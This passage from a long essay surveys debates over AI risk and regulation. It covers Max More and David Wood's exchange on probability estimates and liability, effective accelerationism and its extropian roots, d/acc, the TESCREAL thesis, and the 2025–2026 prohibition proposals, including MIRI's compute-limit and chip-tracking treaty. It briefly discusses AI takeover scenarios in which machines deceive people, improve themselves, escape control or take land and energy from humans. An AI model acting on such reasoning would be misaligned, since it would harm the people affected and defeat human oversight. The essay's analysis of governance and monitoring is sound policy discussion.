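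In his earlier article, More also appealed to comparative advantage, the principle that even an inefficient partner can be worth trading with. As LessWrong readers had pointed out in 2010, this protects people only if the machines can't gain more by replacing them. Suppose a person's work is worth $1 a day to the machines, but the land and energy that keep the person alive are worth $10. The machines would gain from trading with the person, but they would gain more by taking the land and energy. More also expected many AIs with conflicting goals to compete, which would make it much harder for one to take over.

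### Wood's reply

Wood first complained that More had offered only two choices, stopping advanced AI out of fear or hurrying to get its benefits. He compared the situation to that of travellers who reach a dangerous river with a fertile valley on the far side. They can go home or jump in, but they can also look for a better place to cross or build a bridge. Wood called this third course responsible development.

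Three days later More answered in a comment under Wood's post. He denied that he wanted AI as quickly as possible without safety measures, and said that several of his proposals would slow it down. He wrote that if he had been thinking in Wood's two categories, he would have asked for AI companies to be exempt from liability. Instead, he wanted the law to hold both the makers and the users of AI responsible.

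More was right about this. He could also fairly say that none of Wood's four closing recommendations conflicted with his own, since Wood mostly asked for more study of how AI might fail, where regulation had worked, what was new about AI, and how to cross the river safely. Wood named nothing that developers would have to stop doing. In 2025 Wood moved a little towards More's position, arguing on his blog, dw2, that warnings about AI were necessary but that people also needed to hear about the good future they might reach.

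### Multiplying or adding

Wood's second objection was that More had multiplied the probabilities of his conditions to get a very small number, when AI could lead to catastrophe in many separate ways. It might have a design flaw, be hacked, meet a situation its makers hadn't foreseen, or interact badly with other AIs. Wood thought the probabilities of these failures should be added.

If each of the eight conditions independently has a 50% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.5⁸, or about 0.4%. If there are four independent routes to disaster, each with a 10% chance, the chance of avoiding all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, so the chance of a disaster is about 34%. Adding the four chances gives 40%, which is slightly too high because it double-counts cases in which two routes lead to disaster.

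Both calculations are correct: multiplying applies when every condition has to hold for one particular disaster to happen, and combining the routes applies when any one of them would be enough. A full estimate needs both, because each route has its own conditions. Each of Wood's 10% routes, for instance, might require three things to go wrong, each with about a 46% chance.

Wood wrote that a catastrophe would result from a combination of two or more adverse factors, so his own account wasn't purely additive. If four factors each have an independent 10% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least two do is only about 5%.

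The results also depend on whether the events tend to happen together:

| How much the events overlap | All eight conditions hold (50% each) | At least one of four routes leads to disaster (10% each) |
|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 0% | 40% |
| Independent | 0.4% | 34% |
| Completely | 50% | 10% |

Correlation among the conditions raises the first risk figure and can multiply it by more than a hundred. Correlation among the routes lowers the second, but by about two-thirds at most.

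The eight conditions are almost certainly correlated. A highly intelligent machine is more likely to be good at deceiving people, improving itself and escaping control. If the first condition has a 50% chance, and each of the others has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, the chance of all eight is about 10%. Krishnan assumed that his factors were independent, but he acknowledged that "at the extremes all correlations go to 1" and limited his equation to AIs that weren't overwhelmingly clever, which leaves out the superintelligence that worries Yudkowsky most. A reader of Strange Loop Canon correctly proposed estimating each probability on the assumption that all the earlier conditions hold.

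More conceded in his comment that he had been "uneasy about the multiplicative approach". He said that after explaining it he had avoided using it, and had only listed obstacles to an AI disaster. He still thought it mostly suited the specific scenario in which an AI kills everyone, but accepted that Wood's approach made sense for the full range of AI risks. He wasn't sure how much they disagreed.

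A list of obstacles has the same problem even without numbers, because one cause can remove several of them at once. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut off the electricity supply, and the tsunami it caused flooded the backup generators. Someone who had treated the two power sources as independent would have thought the plant much safer than it was. Similarly, a machine clever enough to overcome one of More's obstacles may well be able to overcome the others.

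The estimate also goes out of date. Krishnan described ChatGPT as "entirely reactive", but companies now run AI models as agents and use them in AI research. Three of the conditions are that AIs can pursue goals, act in the world and help to improve themselves. If someone gave every condition a 50% chance in 2023 and now treats those three as settled, the product of the probabilities rises from 0.4% to about 3%.

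*Big bang, low bar* (2023) proposes its title as a slogan for the principle that the greater the possible damage, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. Even a 0.4% risk is not small when everyone could die. With eight billion people alive, a 0.4% chance of extinction means about 31 million deaths on average, roughly the number of people who die from all causes in six months.

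The strongest case against the letter would be that a six-month pause delays the end of all death by six months. Even then, the pause would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.4 percentage points, which is about a ninetieth of the risk if that risk were 34%. Neither side could show that six months of writing safety rules would reduce the risk at all.

### Would an AI agency block everything?

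Wood's third objection was to Max More's account of regulation. More had written that precautionary rules treat innovations as "guilty until proven innocent" and prevent people from learning by trial and error. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) had made the same case using the idea of a learning curve, in which companies make mistakes, improve their designs and lower their costs. It argued that a rule that prevents the mistakes also prevents the improvements.

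This has some support in economics. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a study by Gans, who considered harms that nobody can assess in a laboratory, such as misinformation, disruption to schools and job losses. If people can discover such harms only by using AI, a government has a reason to speed up adoption, because it then learns of them sooner. But this works only if people can then undo the damage.

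Wood answered that regulation should depend on whether a possible failure would be local, which he called "harm", or global, which he called "ruin". He argued that regulators should allow mistakes that cause harm, so that people can learn from them, and be strict only where a mistake could cause ruin. All of Gans's examples are harms in this sense.

More doubted that a real agency would keep to such a distinction. He particularly wanted to avoid a central Department of AI, and gave the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power stations, as a classic example of harmful regulation. He recommended the work of Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied officials as people with interests of their own. An official may lose his job if he approves a reactor that later leaks, but hardly anyone blames him if he refuses a safe one and people die from the smoke of the coal burned instead.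 According to *Radical Optionality*, air pollution that cheaper nuclear power could have prevented has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people.

More also warned of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulator. A captured agency is too lenient towards the companies that captured it, but it can also be too strict with others. For example, large AI companies might persuade an agency to approve their own models and demand impossible paperwork from newcomers.

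The nuclear example partly supports Wood. Even the worst reactor accidents, such as Chernobyl, have been regional disasters that humanity survived and learned from. Under Wood's rule, the commission should have tolerated more risk from power stations than it did. But the example also shows why More was suspicious, because the officials had a strong incentive to treat a local harm as ruin. Wood would need a law that limits the agency to its purpose, for example by denying it power over models below a certain size.

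Wood's line is also hard to draw before anyone has built the system. The institute's limit on training computation is one attempt. At the 2024 workshop, Wood discussed a similar measure, a special licence for buying large quantities of advanced chips. He thought it would gain time but couldn't last, since algorithms and hardware keep improving. The dozen or so people at his table considered many other ideas, including worldwide surveillance and checks on access to dangerous laboratories, and found a serious flaw in nearly all of them.

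### What liability can do

Max More preferred to rely on existing law. He wanted courts to apply product liability, including recalls, along with contract and property law and common-law remedies, which judges have developed case by case. Insurance and other compensation schemes would cover accidents. The two sides agreed on liability, which the institute had also asked for in its letter.

Liability works well when the company can pay. If a faulty AI gives patients the wrong dose, they can sue, and the company has a reason to test the next version more carefully. An insurer may also inspect the company and require precautions before anything goes wrong, doing some of a regulator's work without a government department.

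It works badly for the largest disasters, even those after which courts still function. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and it has about a hundredth of the incentive it should have to prevent the disaster. Recalls don't help either once people have downloaded a model's weights.

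In a 2025 essay, More argued that comparisons with other dangerous technologies couldn't justify a pause. He rejected two popular comparisons: the Manhattan Project's calculation of whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and the international ban on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. He argued that both involved small, controllable systems and measurable risks, whereas AI is "global, diffuse, and inherently uncertain". That is true of AI's use, but training the largest models is much less diffuse because only a few companies can afford it, which is why the institute aimed its pause at training. If the risk is too uncertain to measure, More has no better grounds for calling it small than Yudkowsky has for calling it nearly certain.

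The precautions More supported in 2023 included keeping powerful AI disconnected from potentially dangerous systems and preferring special-purpose AI to general AI. Someone would have to enforce these two before an accident, and courts seldom act that early. Existing regulators could enforce the first without a Department of AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could forbid power stations to let an AI run a reactor, and banking regulators could set similar limits for payment systems. The second has no obvious regulator, because a general model doesn't belong to any one industry. Companies would have to adopt special-purpose AI voluntarily, and participants at Wood's workshop expected some developers to build general AI anyway for the competitive advantage.

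## Effective accelerationism and its claim to extropian descent

Max More opposed the 2023 pause but still wanted some precautions. Effective accelerationists (e/acc) want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and think nearly any attempt to slow it is a mistake. A Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos announced the movement in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led quantum deep learning at Google X. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, he started e/acc to counter "degrowth and doomer movements". The name mocks effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, and many of whom want to slow AI down.

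The claim that e/acc descends from the extropians comes mostly from extropians. Giulio Prisco, who has called himself an extropian since the 1990s, wrote in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023) that the new movement gave him "similar vibes". Verdon, by contrast, defined e/acc partly by its differences from transhumanism. He credited one earlier accelerationist, the British philosopher Nick Land.

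### From heat to markets

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (Jezos and bayeslord, 2022) starts from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation, which holds that when energy flows through matter, the matter can settle into arrangements that absorb more of the energy and give it off as heat. Jezos and bayeslord conclude that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter gets better at this. In their account, life spreads because it is good at this, and intelligence helps living things find more energy. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism moves resources to the most useful of them. They therefore call capitalism "a form of intelligence", and e/acc aims to speed the whole process towards a "technocapital singularity".

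Jezos and bayeslord prefer markets to central control because nobody can model a society well enough to steer it, a reason More would recognise. They add an argument from biology, based on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises a population's average fitness faster when its members differ more. Suppose half the firms in a market don't grow and half grow by 20% a year. The faster half gains a larger share, so average growth rises from 10% in the first year to about 10.9% in the second. If one half shrinks by 10% a year and the other grows by 30%, average growth rises from 10% to about 13.6%. Regulation makes firms more alike, so Jezos and bayeslord expect it to slow progress.

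The calculation assumes that a failing firm harms only itself. If one experiment can destroy all the others, more variety also makes that outcome more likely, and there would then be no experiments left to select from.

E/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Jezos and bayeslord think that minds will have to move into other materials to reach the stars. They also argue that humans would never have existed if every ancestral species had feared its own offshoots, which is true, but most of those species are now extinct. They dismiss the worry that machines might be intelligent without being conscious because they expect conscious minds to outcompete the others, but they offer no evidence for this. If they are wrong, machines that experience nothing could fill the galaxy.

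Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist and Netscape co-founder, brought the movement a much larger audience when he published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* on 16 October 2023. In a passage quoted by the Genetic Literacy Project, he defines accelerationism as the "deliberate propulsion of technological development", meant to keep an upward spiral of technology and capital going forever. But he cares more about human beings than Verdon does. He thinks the population could easily reach 50 billion, as Jones (2023) reported, and he says the techno-capital machine "works for us". E/acc attracts people with two very different hopes, some wanting the machine to work for humans and others wanting it to take their place.

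Andreessen also wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that letting people die by preventing an AI that could have saved them is "a form of murder". 404 Media replied that he was attacking a straw man, since most of his critics like technology too. His argument also leaves out the deaths AI could cause. If delaying a cure is murder, so is rushing out an AI that kills people, and the two risks have to be compared. Bostrom compared them in a 2026 model, in which waiting was often the better choice even though the model counted only people now alive.

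### Can physics tell anyone what to want?

The physics behind e/acc is real but proves less than Jezos and bayeslord think. The theorem they rely on compares a process with its exact reverse. In the simplest case, if a process gives off heat Q to surroundings at temperature T,

probability of running forwards ÷ probability of running backwards = e^(Q/kT),

where k is Boltzmann's constant. If the heat is 5kT, the process is about 148 times as likely to run forwards as backwards. This is why wood burns and smoke and ash don't turn back into wood. It doesn't follow that a forest is more likely to burn than to grow. England's formula for comparing two different outcomes has other terms besides heat, including how easily matter can get from one arrangement to another.

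Thermodynamics also does not describe how fast a process happens, and speed is what accelerationists most want to change. Graphite is more stable than diamond at ordinary pressure, but diamonds last for billions of years because they turn into graphite so slowly.

Jezos and bayeslord then swap one goal for another, beginning with matter that converts free energy into entropy and ending with civilisations that convert it "to utility at grander and grander scales". Physicists can't measure utility as they can entropy. If the aim were to produce entropy, painting the Earth black would help. The planet reflects about 30% of incoming sunlight, and absorbing that as well would turn roughly 2,500 times as much energy into heat as people now use in total. Nobody in e/acc proposes this, because they care about what the energy is used for, and that concern doesn't come from thermodynamics.

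A reader of *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* attacked the phrase "will of the universe" with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines on the grounds that the universe wants her nutrients back. Verdon could reply that a living brain does more for intelligence than a decaying one. But he would then be appealing to the value of intelligence rather than to the will of the universe, since tumours are just as natural as brains. The tendency he describes is also a poor reason to join a movement, because it needs no help if it is irresistible, and people who can resist it need some other reason not to.

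The argument works better as a warning that a halt would be difficult to maintain. Companies and countries that adopt a powerful technology often do gain on those that refuse it, so anyone who wants a halt must sustain it against constant pressure. It may still be worth the effort if what it protects is valuable enough.

### Extropian texts and extropian people

E/acc shares the extropians' politics much more than their values, as a comparison of the founding texts shows.

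| | Extropian Principles (More, 1998 and 2003) | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Extropy, its metaphorical opposite, stands for intelligence, order and vitality; it is not a real force | Producing entropy is a real physical tendency, and people should lean into it |
| Who sets the direction | Each person, by their own judgement | The "will of the universe", working through competition |
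| Faith | Faith in any external force "breeds passivity" | "Faith in the dynamical adaptation process" |
| Risk | "Careful and cautious development", without stifling progress | Standing still is the recipe for catastrophe |
| The individual's survival | An indefinite lifespan is part of the first principle | Not among the aims; intelligence has to survive, in whatever form |

Max More and Guillaume Verdon differ especially sharply on faith. More warned extropians against expecting God, the state or extraterrestrials to solve their problems, while Verdon proposes to trust the universe. More also wrote that extropians "do not pursue technological advance for its own sake".

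But Verdon is wrong to suggest that transhumanists are attached to biology. In 1998, More called humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence", and many extropians hoped to live as uploads. They differ from Verdon mainly in expecting to become the next stage themselves. Verdon is indifferent to who or what does, which is closer to Hans Moravec's view.

Max More discussed e/acc in an essay on the Biostasis Technologies blog on 29 October 2024. His summary, reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, says that e/acc has "unacknowledged roots in extropian transhumanism" and misdescribes transhumanism when contrasting itself with it. He criticises the instruction to follow the will of the universe, but concludes that e/acc is "more right than wrong". That verdict is generous to a movement that had left his first principle out of its aims, but it fits his hope that AGI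 will defeat ageing, whatever other people's reasons for wanting AGI. He also outlines his own variety, longevity accelerationism, or long/acc. The spread of intelligence across the galaxy after everyone now alive had died would meet e/acc's goal but not long/acc's.

The personal links are stronger than the textual ones. Perry E. Metzger founded the Extropians list, as a subscriber learned from old messages before posting *Diminishing degrees of separation* there in May 2001. Max More confirmed this. CryptoCoinsNews quotes Metzger describing himself as a "Transhumanist Market Anarchist". He is now chairman of the Alliance for the Future, a Washington nonprofit lobby group formed in 2024 to oppose what it considers panic about AI. The group's *About Us* page lists Verdon, the founder of e/acc, as a board member.

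Verdon's company is called Extropic, a word More defined in 2003 as describing whatever embodies or furthers extropy. The name is weak evidence of descent from extropianism, because Extropic designs AI hardware around the thermodynamics of systems out of equilibrium, which gave Verdon an independent reason to like a word for the opposite of entropy. The company had raised $14.1 million by December 2023.

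Ecstatic Integration gives a rival account of e/acc's origins, tracing it to the accelerationism that Land and others developed at Warwick University in the 1990s. Andreessen names Land among his "patron saints", which Vice noted with alarm because Land is also known for anti-democratic writing. Ecstatic Integration describes Land's theory as a nihilist version of Californian extropianism, so e/acc may descend from extropianism through Land as well as directly.

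### What the Alliance for the Future wanted

In its manifesto, the Alliance for the Future opposes new agencies and licences for AI and wants governments to ban harmful acts, such as fraud, whatever tools the criminal uses. It argues that nobody punishes every C++ programmer because one of them wrote a virus. It defends open models partly because they save money. Training a large model such as Llama 2 can take tens of millions of dollars in hardware, and if the developer publishes it, others can adapt it without paying that cost again. They can also inspect it for faults and build models with different political leanings.

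The Alliance calls AI a process that companies will use everywhere, and therefore compares regulating it to regulating statistics. But it also says that AI ranges from methods one engineer could write in a night to models that cost billions. A legislator could regulate only the expensive models.

It also quotes the investor Peter Thiel's criticism of "the notion that technology has a momentum or will of its own", which is very close to Verdon's theory. *The Enemies of Progress*, published in From the New World, the newsletter that carried the manifesto, similarly complains that belief in inevitable AGI makes researchers lazy and lets them ignore politics. Lobbying makes sense only if politicians can stop a technology. Brian Chau, the Alliance's director at its launch, was wary of being tied too closely to e/acc.

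### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a middle position in November 2023. He agreed with accelerationists that most technology leaves people better off and that delay can lead to deaths, but he thought AGI was unusually likely to be an exception. In a passage quoted by Unchained, he also complained that both camps had too many plans for giving a small group "extreme and opaque power". He called his alternative d/acc, in which the d stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. It means speeding up technologies that protect people and don't need a central authority to control them.

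Bostrom had already proposed developing protective technologies first. Buterin also favours defences that people can use without trusting whoever is in charge. Clean indoor air is a good example. If each infected person would pass a new virus to three others, filters that stop 70% of infections cut that to 0.9 on average, and the outbreak shrinks. The filters work no matter who made the virus, and they don't help anyone spread it.

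A summit on d/acc in November 2024 covered biological defence, computer security, decentralised AI and longevity. Robin Hanson joined Buterin on its closing panel (Buterin, Hanson and Dourado, *d/acc closing panel*, 2024).

Critics replied that Buterin's examples of successful defence, such as the repair of the ozone layer, all involved problems that people had years to notice and fix. A superintelligence might not give them years, and it might find a way around any filter. Buterin (2025), in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence*, partly addressed this objection. He preferred to begin with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, suggested a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. A 99% cut is a severe restriction for any accelerationist to accept, and some central body would have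 to operate the hardware, even with Buterin's safeguards. D/acc is convincing about pandemics and hacking, but its last resort against superintelligence is a pause.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher and former transhumanist, think these movements share an ideology despite their quarrels. The acronym in the title of their paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists want to spread minds through the universe, and the rationalists are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing. Gebru and Torres argue that this bundle drives the race to build AGI and inherits ideas from twentieth-century eugenics.

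Gebru and Torres have good evidence that the movements overlap. Bostrom was an extropian subscriber, a founder of organised transhumanism and a source of longtermist ideas. Thiel and the programmer Jaan Tallinn both gave money to Yudkowsky's institute and invested early in DeepMind. As evidence of a link to eugenics, Gebru and Torres cite Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of the British Eugenics Society. They also cite a racist message that Bostrom sent to the Extropians list in 1996 and apologised for in 2023. More's Principles rejected coercion, which separates extropians from governments that forcibly sterilised people, though not from every eugenicist.

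The bundle, however, includes both the people who want superintelligence soonest and those who want it banned. Verdon wants more data centres built, while Yudkowsky would have governments bomb illegal ones. Hughes wanted licences and democratic control, and More wanted neither a ban nor a new agency. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* calls transhumanism "a distinctly schismatic discourse". R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine h+ from about 2007 to 2010, told Mindplex that he found the idea of existential risk as lost cosmic potential a "bizarre iteration" of the movement he knew, where people mostly talked about life extension. His recollection is only partly reliable, because Humanity+ adopted a declaration on existential risk in 2009, but it suggests that many transhumanists paid little attention to Bostrom's theory.

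Torres had answered this before the 2024 paper. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, written after OpenAI's board dismissed and reinstated Sam Altman, they treated the fight between effective altruists and accelerationists as a family dispute over how to reach the same future. This is a fair description of Yudkowsky, who still hopes that enhanced people will one day build a safe superintelligence. Molly White, quoted in *Effective obfuscation*, adds that both sides assume AGI is close, and that this distracts people from the harm AI does now.

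Shared hopes for the distant future matter less to the question of what to do this decade. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on well-defined tasks and stop trying to build AGI, so on policy they are closer to Yudkowsky than to Verdon. The belief that AGI may be near has also spread far beyond the bundle, and it is easier to defend now that AI does some of the research at AI companies. The thesis is useful for tracing who met whom and who paid for what, but a person's place in the bundle does not reliably predict whether they would support a ban.

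### From manifestos to campaign money

Several technology investors close to e/acc backed Donald Trump in 2024. The following year the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate removed it after opposition from both parties, as Fortune (2025) reported. That August, Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed a new political fund, Leading the Future. The fund would support candidates who favoured AI development and oppose those who didn't, according to Transformer's *AI embraces crypto’s dirty politics*. Its model was Fairshake, a cryptocurrency fund that had helped to unseat Senator Sherrod Brown.

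According to Blavity, Leading the Future had raised more than $100 million by 2026, while Guardrails Alliance, a rival that wanted AI safety laws, had about $5 million. In May 2026, RealClearBooks' *Superhuman Fantasies* observed that e/acc had gained ground among Silicon Valley technologists and the new right. Andreessen's firm reissued its podcast about his manifesto on 1 January, so he evidently still stands by it.

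The successful arguments have been more conventional than Verdon's. Collin McCune, who runs government affairs for Andreessen's firm, warned that America would lose its economic strength and national security if it adopted bad policy. His argument did not mention entropy, and extropians never aimed to keep one nation ahead of its rivals.

The moratorium also fits badly with e/acc's own theory. The movement distrusts central control, but it was asking Congress to overrule every state legislature. Jezos and bayeslord want as much variety as possible in how societies govern themselves, and More wanted many social experiments running at once. Fifty states with different AI laws would be such an experiment, and a moratorium would stop it. Companies do reasonably complain that one large state's strict law can force them to change a product everywhere, which also reduces variety.

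## The prohibition proposals of 2025 and 2026 and the Humanity+ debate

While investors close to e/acc were asking Congress to block state regulation of AI, others wanted governments to prevent the development of superintelligence. Yudkowsky's colleagues had drafted a treaty by August 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition that October, and two members of Congress introduced a bill in September 2026. In January 2026, Yudkowsky debated the subject online with Max More, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More, whom he knew from the Extropians list.

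### A prohibition with two conditions

The institute had asked for a six-month pause in 2023. Its new one-sentence statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to last at least until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute still wanted companies to build AI tools for particular problems in health, energy and education. The signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry.

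The statement doesn't specify who would enforce the prohibition, who would decide whether scientists agreed, or what share of the public had to approve. In a poll the institute released with the statement, 64% of Americans wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and only 5% supported unregulated development. Max Tegmark used the 5% figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", which doesn't follow, because a person can want regulation and still want America to win the race.

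Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, told the institute that the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. That fairly describes the first condition, which resembles the rule that a drug company must test a medicine before selling it. But drug companies know how to run those tests, while nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be controllable, so the prohibition could last a few years or a century.

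### The draft treaty

Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked out how governments might enforce such a prohibition. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would be the first members of its governing council. The coalition would forbid training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted.

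These limits are low enough that no company could legally retrain the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier draft, compared AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog. He wanted to brake early because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous machine.

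Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing AI chips, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Scher estimated that about three factories worldwide make the crucial part of all such chips. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would hardly affect people with gaming computers.

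At a generous 10¹⁵ useful operations a second each, sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower training limit and two years to reach the upper one. Someone with sixteen hidden chips could therefore carry out a run that needed approval, but would need many more to carry out a forbidden one quickly. They might link a hundred hidden groups of sixteen, but chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. Scher suggested slowing the connections between groups of inspected chips, which would hamper training but still let each group run finished models.

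The treaty would also restrict research, because more efficient training methods would undermine its limit on the size of training runs. If efficiency tripled every year, then after three years a run at the limit would achieve as much as one 27 times larger does today. Scher called a ban on AI research "only a little crazy", since governments already forbid some kinds of research, but he admitted that verifying compliance was a weak point. Research is harder to detect than a training run because scientists can develop ideas without a building full of chips.

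Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would deprive the world of useful AI, end America's lead, risk exposing secrets to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian government. They think it might have to last for decades, and they concede that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

One part of the plan is already out of date. In August 2025 Scher thought that nobody had trained a dangerous model, so a treaty could forbid large training runs and let everyone use the models that existed. He said the limits would have to change if dangerous models already existed. A year later, Claude was leading a quarter of Anthropic's AI research, and in September 2026 OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity. A treaty signed now would probably have to control the use of such models as well as the training of new ones. Inspectors would then have to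 know what was running on the chips, which is much more intrusive than checking for training runs.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two leading progressives, unveiled their bill on 23 September 2026. Earlier that month, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, had said the bill was meant to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that people can't control. The extropians had also feared concentrated power, but they would have been very unlikely to propose a new government department in response.

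The bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit their plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one. The new department and the State Department would also seek international agreements on a ban. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that some violations would carry penalties of up to 20 years in prison, and that several employees of leading AI companies had endorsed the bill.

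Sanders and Casar's summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A machine that matches people is AGI, so under that definition the permanent ban would begin well before superintelligence as the Future of Life Institute defines it. Cappelletti, describing the bill itself three weeks after the sponsors announced it, wrote only of systems that exceed human ability. Both descriptions also cover machines that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

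The bill goes further and bans any system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first of the six characteristics, the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Others include a system's capacity to deceive people, modify its own functions and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

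The sponsors had said that existing models can automate research and break into computers. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw the leading models in use today. The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, and a company would find it hard to argue that it didn't know about abilities it had advertised. Casar said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. But a program that designs medicines can often design poisons too, so some medical tools might have a forbidden trait.

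The three texts would treat the same activities very differently:

| Activity | 2025 statement | Draft treaty | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a general model with 10²⁵ operations | Allowed, unless the aim is superintelligence | Forbidden | Probably paused, then subject to approval |
| Selling access to today's best models | Allowed | Allowed, on monitored chips | Apparently forbidden |
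| Publishing a more efficient training method | Allowed | Probably forbidden | Apparently allowed |
| Running an agent at home that rewrites its own code | Allowed | Allowed | Apparently forbidden |

OmegaClaw, the small experimental agent from Goertzel's colleagues, is an example of the last activity. It is a strange target for a law meant to protect humanity, which shows why the treaty's limit on computing power is easier to apply than a list of traits. But a limit on new training runs doesn't address dangerous models that already exist, and the sponsors' list is at least an attempt to do so.

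The bill is unlikely to pass, and it will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" for the next Congress against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs better AI, and hoped that some Republicans would support it. Reason points out that the September bill uses the phrase once and never defines it. Casar faces the same problem of definition that Dan Fabulich raised in 2000, when he asked whether lawmakers would ban debuggers. A workable law would have to specify how much AI research a machine may do and provide for someone other than the company to measure it.

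### A delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project's July 2026 plan to postpone superintelligence until 2040 relies on a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Several companies in several countries would increase their systems' abilities gradually, over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of its six authors, told Axios that the companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their safety work.

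A transhumanist who distrusts monopolies should find this proposal easier to accept than the others. Many developers would keep working, they would publish most of what they learn, and the slowdown would have an end date. The proposal also addresses Bostrom's worry that openness makes a race closer, because companies bound by a verified slowdown have less reason to cut corners when a rival catches up.

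MIRI's researchers want to restrict work on better training methods, while the AI Futures Project would let outsiders see that work. This openness is a weakness because a government that stayed out of the deal could use the published methods and would need only enough chips. The 2040 plan therefore depends on tracking chips at least as much as the draft treaty does. Kokotajlo accepted that politicians might not listen, but still thought it worth recommending what would be good.

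### The Mindplex objections

Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) appeared within days of the Future of Life Institute's statement. Its transhumanist writer thinks a ban would fail, would be dangerous if it succeeded in the West, and would be wrong in any case.

No leading company had paused after the 2023 letter. The writer saw no reason why another petition should do better when investors, armies and governments all wanted the technology, and compared it to asking oil companies to stop drilling voluntarily. But the institute was now asking for a prohibition, which would not be voluntary. Scher and colleagues admit that no government will adopt their agreement immediately. They wrote it so that leaders would have a plan ready if they changed their minds, and they propose introducing it in stages.

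The claim that a ban would be futile is therefore a forecast about politics, and Scher supplied some evidence for it. The international ban on CFCs is often cited as a precedent for AI treaties, but he pointed out that the CFC market had been worth about $10 billion, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion. By late 2026 a ban had become a bill in Congress, which is further than the 2023 letter got but still far from a treaty.

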